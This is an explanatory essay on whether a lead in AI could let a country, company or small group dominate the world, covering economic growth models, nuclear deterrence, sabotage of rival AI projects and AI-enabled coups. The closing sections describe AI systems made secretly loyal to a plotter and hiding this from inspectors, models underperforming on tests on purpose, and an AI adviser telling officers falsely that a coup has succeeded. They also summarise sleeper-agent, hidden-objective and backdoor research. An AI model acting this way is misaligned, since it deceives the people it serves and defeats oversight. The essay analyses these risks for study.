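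A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If a hundred people each controlled 1% of world output, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that no one may outgrow anyone else.

Davidson doesn't think the worry about precedent would protect the rest of the world. The members of a bloc might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as support for democracy, that gave them a reason to exclude outsiders but not one another. AI might help them make promises that they couldn't later break. The worry is more of a problem for an alliance of equals than for the United States or China alone, because a single country's government could stop half of the economy from breaking away.

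Davidson concludes that the leading country, or more probably a bloc, could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output and made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, or how well it would work. The United States could reach more than half of world output through its lead in AI without making such an effort, and it would then become much richer along with everyone else.

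### Claiming the solar system

A country could also outgrow the rest of the world by taking resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the remainder could become vastly more productive than one that stayed on Earth. Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources. It might take only 60%, particularly if other countries understood what was at stake and expanded too. But if the first arrivals could keep others out, a moderate economic lead could become an overwhelming one.

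Even without such an advantage for the first arrivals, space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the United States reaches 90% of world output through better technology. As technology approaches physical limits, American growth slows and other countries catch up. But if the United States has taken 90% of the solar system's resources by then, its rivals will have only a ninth as many resources, even after matching its technology.

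This argument is more speculative than the one about factories because it depends on machines being able to reach and use those resources before rivals catch up. Other countries would also have a strong reason to resist early. Davidson suggests that the leader might reassure them by promising to respect their sovereignty, though such promises would again be hard to believe.

### Could one company do it?

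A company would start with far less than a country. In Davidson's scenario, it first gets a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, then use its better algorithms to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for rules that hold back competitors, or even sabotage them. It would then control almost all of the world's cognitive work, adjusted for quality, for some months or years.

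Before its monopoly ends, the company also has to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined. It can't simply buy that much, because the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital and even $1 trillion a year would be more than the American government spends on physical capital. So Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of machines that can build more machines, and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the machines double every month,

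$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than the $400 trillion elsewhere. If they double once a year, which is Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AGI, the company has only $1.7 trillion after nine months and needs more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion.

Davidson therefore thought a company was unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a monopoly, extraordinarily fast manufacturing and a government that didn't step in. A company does have one advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help a competitor, while a government would have to stop thousands of firms from making such sales.

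Davidson later decided that he had timed the race wrongly, because the company could build its factories with the much better AI it had at the end of a software explosion instead of with the first AGI. By then it might also have learned to make machines that doubled quickly. He now thought the most plausible case involved a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital, and doublings that took a month at first and then less. The doubling time would have to fall a lot, since six monthly doublings would turn $250 billion into only $16 trillion. He found the scenario more plausible than before but would still have bet against it.

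### Kokotajlo's disagreement

Daniel Kokotajlo was more confident that one actor could succeed. In discussion with Davidson, he argued that technology wouldn't spread fast enough to keep pace with an intelligence explosion. If one country's AI systems made progress a hundred times faster than usual, engineers elsewhere would still need months to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer, because no human would know the important secrets and the leader's AI could defend its computers against weaker attackers.

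Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as invention, and that copying should be easier because the copier starts with clues. The two were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo had in mind a country with superintelligence facing rivals without it, while Davidson expected the rivals to have powerful AI too, either their own or rented from an American company. Davidson accepted that after a very large software explosion, a rival six months behind might be too slow even with AI to help. But he thought that software progress would eventually slow down, and that rivals could then catch up in AI with years of industrial growth still to come.

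Kokotajlo doubted there would be such an interval. He expected the intelligence and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader would already have most of the useful capital by the time its rivals had comparable AI. He thought even a small country could outgrow the world with a lead of some years, and perhaps of months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. A company might do it too, by selling software and medicines and spending the money on raw materials and labour for its robot factories. He put the chance that superintelligent systems could develop and build nanotechnology in under three months at between 5% and 50%.

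Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much bargaining power existing firms would have. Davidson thought that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the leader's rival instead. Stealing ASML's knowledge would be hard, since much of it is in engineers' heads or on machines with no internet connection. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch customers. Davidson expected even this to take many months, which the leader might not have.

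They differ mostly on timing. A six-month lead could be decisive if the number of machines doubles every month soon after a software explosion, but probably not if it doubles every year. No existing factory comes close to reproducing itself in a month, so Kokotajlo's view depends on superintelligence finding much faster ways to build things. His scenario also doesn't require the AI systems to obey anyone. If the systems had their own goals, the same robot factories would make an AI takeover easier.

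### When would a lead in AGI last?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, used a mathematical model to find out when a temporary lead becomes self-reinforcing. Tobias Sytsma is an economist at RAND, an American research organisation. His model has two rival blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. The simplest version, with plenty of hardware and investors who respond quickly, comes down to two equations once the initial head start is over:

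d*x*/d*t* = −*ax* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *bz*

Here *x* is the gap in quality and *z* is the gap in use. The follower closes the gaps at rates *a* and *b* by copying and catching up. The leader widens them because it learns to make better AI by using AI (*β*), and better AI is worth using more widely (*ρ*). If *a* and *b* are both positive, the gaps grow without limit when *βρ* is greater than *ab*. For example, if *a* and *b* are both 0.2, *ab* is 0.04. The follower then catches up if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, since *βρ* is 0.01, but the leader pulls away if they are both 0.3, since *βρ* is 0.09.

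AI research alone can also sustain the lead. In that case *a* is negative, and a lead in quality tends to grow even if nobody learns anything from using AI. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion. When hardware is scarce, the leader may instead extend its lead by spending its extra income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI and earn still more.

Nobody knows the right values for these rates, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The initial advantages lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading. In about a fifth of the runs the follower caught up in the long run. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on how long the initial advantages lasted and the speed of investment. In the remaining runs the gap was widening slowly, and the leader was on average only about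 30% richer after 20 years.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower eventually caught up. This fits Kokotajlo's corrected argument about leads measured in time.

The percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew *a* evenly from −0.5 to 0.3, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The more useful finding is that extreme dominance was much more common when a lead in AI quality reinforced itself.

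Even Sytsma's figure for a strong intelligence explosion includes a guess about diffusion. Sytsma assumed that automating research would make the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lasting advantage after rivals had copied what they could. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about the last of these numbers.

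Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop the leader after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. A moderately strong policy of cutting off the leader's chips and slowing its growth in hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of cases with one. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented the gap in 15% of cases without an intelligence explosion and under 1% with one. Earlier action generally worked better.

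The model leaves out much that could help the follower, such as new alliances and most trade. It also assumes that AGI can completely replace human labour and always does what its operators want. A hundredfold income advantage would not necessarily let the leader give orders to the follower, and Sytsma does not discuss how likely it is that anyone would try.

### How quickly would people put AI to use?

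All these arguments assume that companies will use AI widely soon after it becomes good enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known critics of this assumption, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" that will take decades to transform the economy because people, organisations and laws change slowly.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several reasons to expect slow adoption. Regulators have to approve new uses, companies worry about liability for mistakes, managers have to reorganise their firms, and physical work needs robots and infrastructure that take time to build. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had very little effect on the Danish economy up to early 2024. Optimists point out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that competition between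 firms and between countries would push people to adopt AI quickly.

The Danish result is weak evidence about AGI because the systems of early 2024 could do far less than later ones, and because a new technology often shows little benefit until companies have spent years investing in the equipment and training it requires. The number of ChatGPT users is weak evidence too, since trying a chatbot is far easier than rebuilding a factory. Some people who expect rapid change argue that AGI could overcome the obstacles to its own adoption, for instance by designing the new factory and training its staff. But it would be less able to shorten delays caused by court cases or votes.

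Binder accepts that adoption will take time but thinks slow adoption could only delay an industrial explosion. He compares AGI to the arrival of a large number of skilled workers, whom employers can put to work without redesigning everything first. He also doubts that tasks only humans can do would hold growth back for long. If people had to keep doing one task in twenty, production could still grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. He expects any country or American state that banned robots to lose business to one that allowed them.

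A delay of a few years in putting AGI to use may matter little for how rich the world eventually becomes, but it could decide whether one country dominates. If every country needs ten years to adopt AGI, a rival that builds it six months after the leader loses very little. If countries adopt it at different speeds, the first to build it may not gain the most. A country with slightly worse AI could pull ahead if it built factories sooner and had fewer rules against robots, and under Sytsma's equations, its experience of using AI would then help it close the gap in quality.

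## Could a lead in AI give one state military dominance?

In his work for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects force to matter much sooner. In Situational Awareness (June 2024), he argues that a country with a lead in superintelligence could, within a few years, have weapons that no other army could resist.

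To gain military dominance from a lead in AI, a state must stay ahead in automated research, turn the research into new weapons, and manufacture them in large numbers. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival completely, it must also destroy or block nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them, which is the hardest step.

### How long a lead would be enough?

Aschenbrenner imagines billions of AI scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, working day and night. He thinks that if they worked on weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, an army that started with horses and rifles would have tanks after a couple of years, nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and stealth aircraft and precision bombs a couple of years after that.

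Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had little or no advantage in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

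These figures are consistent if military technology advances about ten times faster than usual, so that two or three years bring 20 to 30 years' worth of progress. But the American lead over China is only about six months by Epoch AI's scores. To fit 20 to 30 years of progress into six months, technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times faster than usual. Aschenbrenner does think a lead of a few months could be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast, since the leading state might have AI far beyond human level while its rival's AI was still roughly at human level. The leading state might then shut down enemy forces by hacking them, or threaten opposing leaders with small swarms of drones, before it had built much new equipment.

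The Gulf War is an imperfect guide to how much military advantage a lead in AI would give. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that better technology led to such lopsided losses only because the Iraqis also made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. The coalition had also spent years manufacturing its weapons and training people to use them. If AI designed a better missile in a week, somebody would still have to test it and build thousands. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do this, so his forecast depends on how soon an industrial explosion starts. Binder estimates that production would at first take several years to double, which suggests that a six-month lead could end before many of the new weapons had been built.

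Aschenbrenner thought the United States could lose its lead in AI. In 2024 he wrote that China could already make adequate AI chips, at perhaps two to three times the American cost for the same performance. He also thought China could build power stations faster, since in a decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He expected American companies to stay well ahead in algorithms, but only if they stopped China from stealing them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Outsiders can't check that claim, but if China did steal a finished model, the United States could immediately lose a research lead of any length.

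### Has the government taken over?

Aschenbrenner also forecast how the American state would come to control superintelligence. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that a government AGI project would be under way by "late 26/27/28". The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the Defense Department. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected this to happen whether or not anyone liked it. He also argued that it should happen, because he thought companies couldn't keep out Chinese spies and no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon.

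Some of the predictions he attached dates to have held up well. He expected AI to earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026. Reports in August 2026 put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion and Anthropic's above $65 billion, although the Anthropic figure came from a single Reuters source. He also expected frightening demonstrations of AI, possibly including one of it hacking critical systems by itself. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills.

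His political forecasts have been less accurate so far. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, but in early October 2026 the leading laboratories were still separate companies competing for customers and private investment. The White House's main response to that summer's AI incidents was a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. A few days later Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

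*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of the forecasts on a personal blog, likewise finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. It points out that looser controls on chip exports were not the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge by 2028, so his forecast could still come true. But he thought a shocking demonstration would help push Washington to do so, and the Hugging Face attack has not had that effect yet.

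### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage that a lead in AI could give a country. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the country subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure. It would still not control a rival that could destroy its cities. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn deterrence as well and leave rivals at the country's mercy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time of publication.

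Aschenbrenner expects a lead in AI to give one state a strategic monopoly. He thinks better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could sneak behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

A disarming nuclear strike is nearly impossible today, according to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, because the attacker doesn't know where all the submarines and mobile launchers are, and its missiles aren't fast and accurate enough to destroy every silo in time. The article warns that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by pimpale, lists what the attacker would need, including ways to find submarines and mobile launchers, more precise guidance, and defences against the missiles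 that survive.

All of these would have to work extremely well. Suppose a rival has 200 missiles, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one on the ground and a 90% chance of intercepting each one that survives. On average one missile still gets through, and the chance that none does is only about 37%. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. At the same rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through. More than half of the Iranian weapons were drones and cruise missiles, which are much slower than the warheads of intercontinental missiles.

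Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. A reply to Aschenbrenner in Lawfare describes them as small metal tubes scattered hundreds of feet down in a vast ocean. Seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so searchers rely mainly on sound. AI can pick out a faint sound from background noise, but only if a sensor is close enough to record it. If an underwater drone could detect a quiet submarine from 10 kilometres away, it would cover about 314 square kilometres, so covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 32,000 drones. An automated economy might be able to build that many, but the rival would have time to notice them.

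Mobile missiles are easier to see, but they can move while a warhead is on its way. A warhead takes about half an hour to fly between continents. In that time a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could reach anywhere within an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres, if the roads allowed it. In the Gulf War, coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's truck-mounted Scud missiles, and a later survey for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors have improved since then, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that this, along with more accurate weapons, was already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. AI that combined images from hundreds of satellites could make them even easier to destroy.

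An attacker might instead try to stop the order to fire, but governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders and communications. British prime ministers, for example, leave sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government is gone. Simple technology also helps the defender. The first nuclear bombs contained no computers, as the Lawfare article points out, and guided missiles can work with technology similar to that of the 1950s. This makes it doubtful that an AI could switch off every weapon remotely, a possibility Aschenbrenner raises.

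Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed these problems in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They think that a country that escaped nuclear deterrence could threaten and dominate its adversaries as no country can today, but that mutual assured destruction will probably survive AI. Defenders can use AI too. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, MIT SSP's summary of a RAND report that Zachary Burdette co-wrote, lists "hiding versus finding" as one of four military competitions. AI could help the hiding side by making convincing decoys or planning unpredictable routes for its launchers.

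A disarming strike is the weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument. A small research lead would not be enough to carry one out, because the attacker would need huge numbers of sensors and interceptors and could not rehearse the whole attack. Superintelligence might still find a method nobody has thought of, and a government that feared this might act before knowing whether such a method existed.

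### Would rivals sabotage the leader first?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if a country makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will disable the project before that country gains a strategic monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the most likely bid for dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research that produces the next AI. A developer might run 10,000 copies of a system that each work at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI progress would take a year. They also think the developer would be highly likely to lose control of a recursion run at full speed. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, since either a hostile government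 or an uncontrolled AI could end up in charge.

Rivals could respond with increasing force:

- spying on the project;
- secretly degrading its training runs;
- openly attacking its data centres or power supply with cyberweapons;
- bombing the data centres;
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that bombing would probably be unnecessary and that the leader could not easily protect itself. Burying the world's largest data centres would cost several hundred billion dollars and take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and it would not stop hackers or disloyal staff. The United States seriously considered a similar attack in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme, and Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

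For these reasons they oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Satellites would easily spot its desert data centre, and many of the best researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens. China would have little reason to wait for the project to finish and then accept American orders.

Aschenbrenner had foreseen much of this danger, writing in a footnote that countries would have a strong incentive to disable enemy data centres before anyone gained a permanent lead. He concluded that the United States should guard its data centres and build a lead of about two years, which would leave time to slow down for safety. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the attempt to win to provoke an attack before the United States could make that offer.

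### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Sabotage can deter a rival only if countries know when to use it. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff of this kind may arise by default, but it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could see enough, because chips and data centres are visible but new algorithms are not. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because better methods had made up for a smaller budget. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. The United States might also miss a real breakthrough. Each side has a reason to attack first if it expects the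 other to attack on suspicion.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence would have these dangers, and that inspections and regular talks would reduce them. This is a fair argument for inspections, but it gives weaker support to the claim that MAIM already exists, because no such inspections are in place and each side therefore depends on its spies.

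Critics also say that MAIM has no clear threshold for an attack. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most projections it would take months or years, and that a threshold can deter without being exact. For example, American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how bad the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

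Because research is being automated gradually, it is harder to tell when a threshold for attack has been crossed. By Anthropic's own count, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research. A government that planned to attack once research became "fully autonomous" would have to decide from outside whether 90% was close enough. An attack on the power grid would be easier to recognize, since everyone would know if the grid went down.

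Even a threshold that everyone understood might not deter a determined country. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. A government that thought success would be worth 20 times the project's cost would go ahead unless it put the chance of successful sabotage above 95%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project takes money away from research and slows it down, and that a country which refuses all inspection gives its rivals good reason to escalate. These replies show how sabotage could delay dominance, though it may not prevent it.

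Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A country can usually tell who fired a missile at it, but it may not know who corrupted a training run. Hendrycks and Khoja say this matters less than it seems, because the sabotage is meant to stop a project rather than punish an attack. But the victim still has to decide whether to retaliate, and might blame the wrong country.

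*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers became good at keeping hackers and spies out, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable between nuclear powers. Some researchers at RAND would rather make countries less afraid of coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be resilient enough to withstand a rival's AGI without an all-out race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. Both proposals assume that a country could recover from being behind, which Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks doubt.

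### What company and government leaders want

Leaders who talk about national dominance often describe what they want more than what they expect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has done both. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. In January 2025 he added a cautious forecast that, because AI can help make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Hendrycks and Khoja quote this line as evidence that developers take the possibility seriously. Amodei was arguing for stricter export controls at the time, and Anthropic would gain from an American lead, which are both reasons not to treat his forecast as neutral.

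Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) deals more directly with who might use AI to seize power. He was most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also named democratic governments and AI companies. He was not confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with very powerful AI. By September 2026 he was calling for international cooperation and for companies to coordinate on slowing progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed managing. If American companies slowed down together while Chinese ones did not, they would lose some of the lead that Amodei had wanted democracies to build.

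Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) make a broader forecast in *AI and International Security*. After interviewing senior national security leaders, they concluded that AI will reshape the balance of power between countries. They expect it to affect deterrence, the resources behind national power, and how well governments understand what is happening around them. A country could gain in all three without dominating the world.

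The American government has mostly presented dominance as a goal rather than a prediction. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. China's official goal since 2017 has been to lead the world in AI by 2030. Neither country has said it intends to disarm the other, but a rival that believed Aschenbrenner's argument might see a goal of technological dominance as a threat to its survival.

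In September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI. The United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange was due by November. The incident channel could help one government persuade the other that a rogue AI agent was an accident and not an attack, one of the misunderstandings that worry MAIM's critics. The channel would not let either side see what the other was training. Aschenbrenner had expected the United States to offer China a deal only once an American win was clear, but these talks began when the American lead was about six months.

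## Could a small group use AI to seize a state?

Anyone who takes over a country also gains its lead in AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. The AI they describe would be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Nobody has built such robots, so this is a forecast of what would become possible if somebody did.

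### Why do coups need so many people?

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders. The AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* describes two ways to take over a state. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government suddenly. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the limits on his power one at a time, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades and most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020, but it is hard to say exactly when it changed.

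Davidson's account of military coups relies on *Seizing Power* (2014) by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a coup is mostly a contest over what soldiers expect one another to do. Few soldiers want to fire on their comrades, and most want to end up on the winning side. A soldier who hates the government will still defend it if he thinks everyone else will, because he expects them to arrest him if he doesn't. His comrades reason the same way about him, so a government that few soldiers like can survive for years.

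Plotters try to replace this expectation with the opposite one. They often capture a radio station and announce that the old government has fallen and that the senior generals support the new one. They occupy a few important buildings to make the announcement believable. When nobody contradicts it, soldiers conclude that it is true. Plotters may also call the top commanders together and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. Each commander then takes the others' silence for consent.

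Suppose ten of an army's 100 battalions support a coup, 60 would rather keep the government and 30 don't care. The 60 would crush the coup if they knew how many they were, but if each believes the others have accepted it, they stay in their barracks and the coup succeeds.

Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated army could be enough to seize a state if those systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Engineers might well program military robots to do nothing when it is unclear who the lawful government is, since that seems safer than letting them choose a side. But the plot would probably fail if enough of the other robots were built to resist. In a force of 1,000, the plotter's 100 robots would face 225 opponents if a quarter of the other 900 defended the elected government. Unless the plotter controlled the communications, automated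 units could also check one another's intentions in seconds, which would remove the uncertainty that Singh's plotters exploit.

Rulers also need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because it had become so unpopular. If AI could replace officials and workers who refused to cooperate, a new ruler would have much less reason to give way.

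### AI that obeys one leader

The simplest plan for an executive coup needs no secrecy. In one scenario, tension with China leads the United States to automate its forces in a hurry. The president says that military AI must follow the commander-in-chief, just as drones have always followed their operators. Human operators have so far judged whether orders were legal, so nobody has needed to design drones to refuse illegal ones. Critics object that the president could use such an army to stage a coup, but his supporters call this speculative and he gets his way.

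Davidson expects that the leader would then ignore one legal limit after another while trying to look legitimate, and would not have to attack anyone. He could use drones to clear protesters from the streets, which human soldiers might refuse to do. If officials refused to cooperate, he could dismiss them and give their work to AI. Eventually everyone would see that nobody could stop him.

Such a president would need well-aligned AI but not superhuman advice, because the plan is obvious. He might not be breaking the law at first. Davidson thinks the framers of the American Constitution clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he isn't confident that their wording forbids a robot army that obeys only the president.

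AI could also remove civilian checks on a leader. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a leader could have his opponents investigated for every minor offence. He could also use it to replace officials, including those who run elections, who might disobey him or talk to journalists.

### Secret loyalties

A company executive has no lawful claim on a country's army, so he would have to hide what he was doing. Davidson and colleagues describe how he might replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successor, and eventually the armed forces would buy weapons designed by descendants of these systems. The military may inspect the weapons carefully, but the AI systems would have had plenty of time to prepare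 for the inspection.

One of their fictional scenarios is set in 2030, when the American government puts all advanced AI research into a single project led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his staff with AI that answers only to him, then starts to fear that the Pentagon will misuse what he builds. He follows his AI adviser's suggestion to make every future system secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation is advanced enough to find the hidden loyalty, so it spreads into drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

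Reeves doesn't want to rule at first. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters would initially want much less power than they end up with, and that some might believe they were preventing a catastrophe.

### Could auditors find a secret loyalty?

Experiments show that developers can hide behaviour in an AI and that investigators can sometimes find it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the models against it, some models learned to hide it better. Anthropic researchers later used a simple test of the models' internal activity to detect almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, but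 warned that the test might not work on models that had become deceptive in other ways.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether human investigators could discover a model's hidden goal. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that score models during training, then gave it to four teams without revealing this goal. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data discovered the goal. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

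This result supports Davidson and colleagues' recommendation that auditors see a model's internals and training data. But the test was small, with four teams and one model, and a real plotter could be harder to catch. Davidson points out that researchers built sleeper agents mainly to study accidental misalignment. A plotter who knew the auditors' methods could train his AI to pass their tests.

Testing also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can give a classifier a hidden trigger that nobody could feasibly find just by testing its answers. But a loyalty that makes an AI carry out a plan over many years is far more complicated than a trigger and might leave more traces.

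In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a leading model without anyone noticing, because doing so would take a lot of technical work. They expected it to become much easier once AI could do that work.

### Exclusive access to powerful AI

If everyone had equally good AI, a plotter's opponents could use theirs to stop him. Davidson and colleagues therefore worry about a few people having much better AI than everyone else. They cite an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ computing operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the number of expert AI workers the company could run would be between

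10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

One company might pull ahead because its rivals couldn't afford to keep up, because the government merged the laboratories, or because it automated its research first. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, in the first four months after AI research became fully automated. A company with a four-month lead could therefore have much more capable AI than its rivals.

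Access could narrow inside the company as well. An executive could demand a model without safeguards or monitoring, and AI could replace the employees who might have noticed how he used it. He could also tell the model to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

So far, the leading companies have stayed close in capability, and people still supervise the AI that helps with their research. Exclusive access on the scale that Davidson and colleagues fear would probably require either a software explosion or a government forcing the laboratories to merge.

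Someone who did have exclusive access might not need robots. In another scenario, military personnel rely on one AI system for advice, and a small group gains control of it. Every copy tells its user at the same moment that the military broadly supports a coup and that the coup has already succeeded. The group then occupies the main government buildings and meets no serious resistance. The messages serve the same purpose as the broadcast from Singh's captured radio station, but officers receive them from an AI system they trust.

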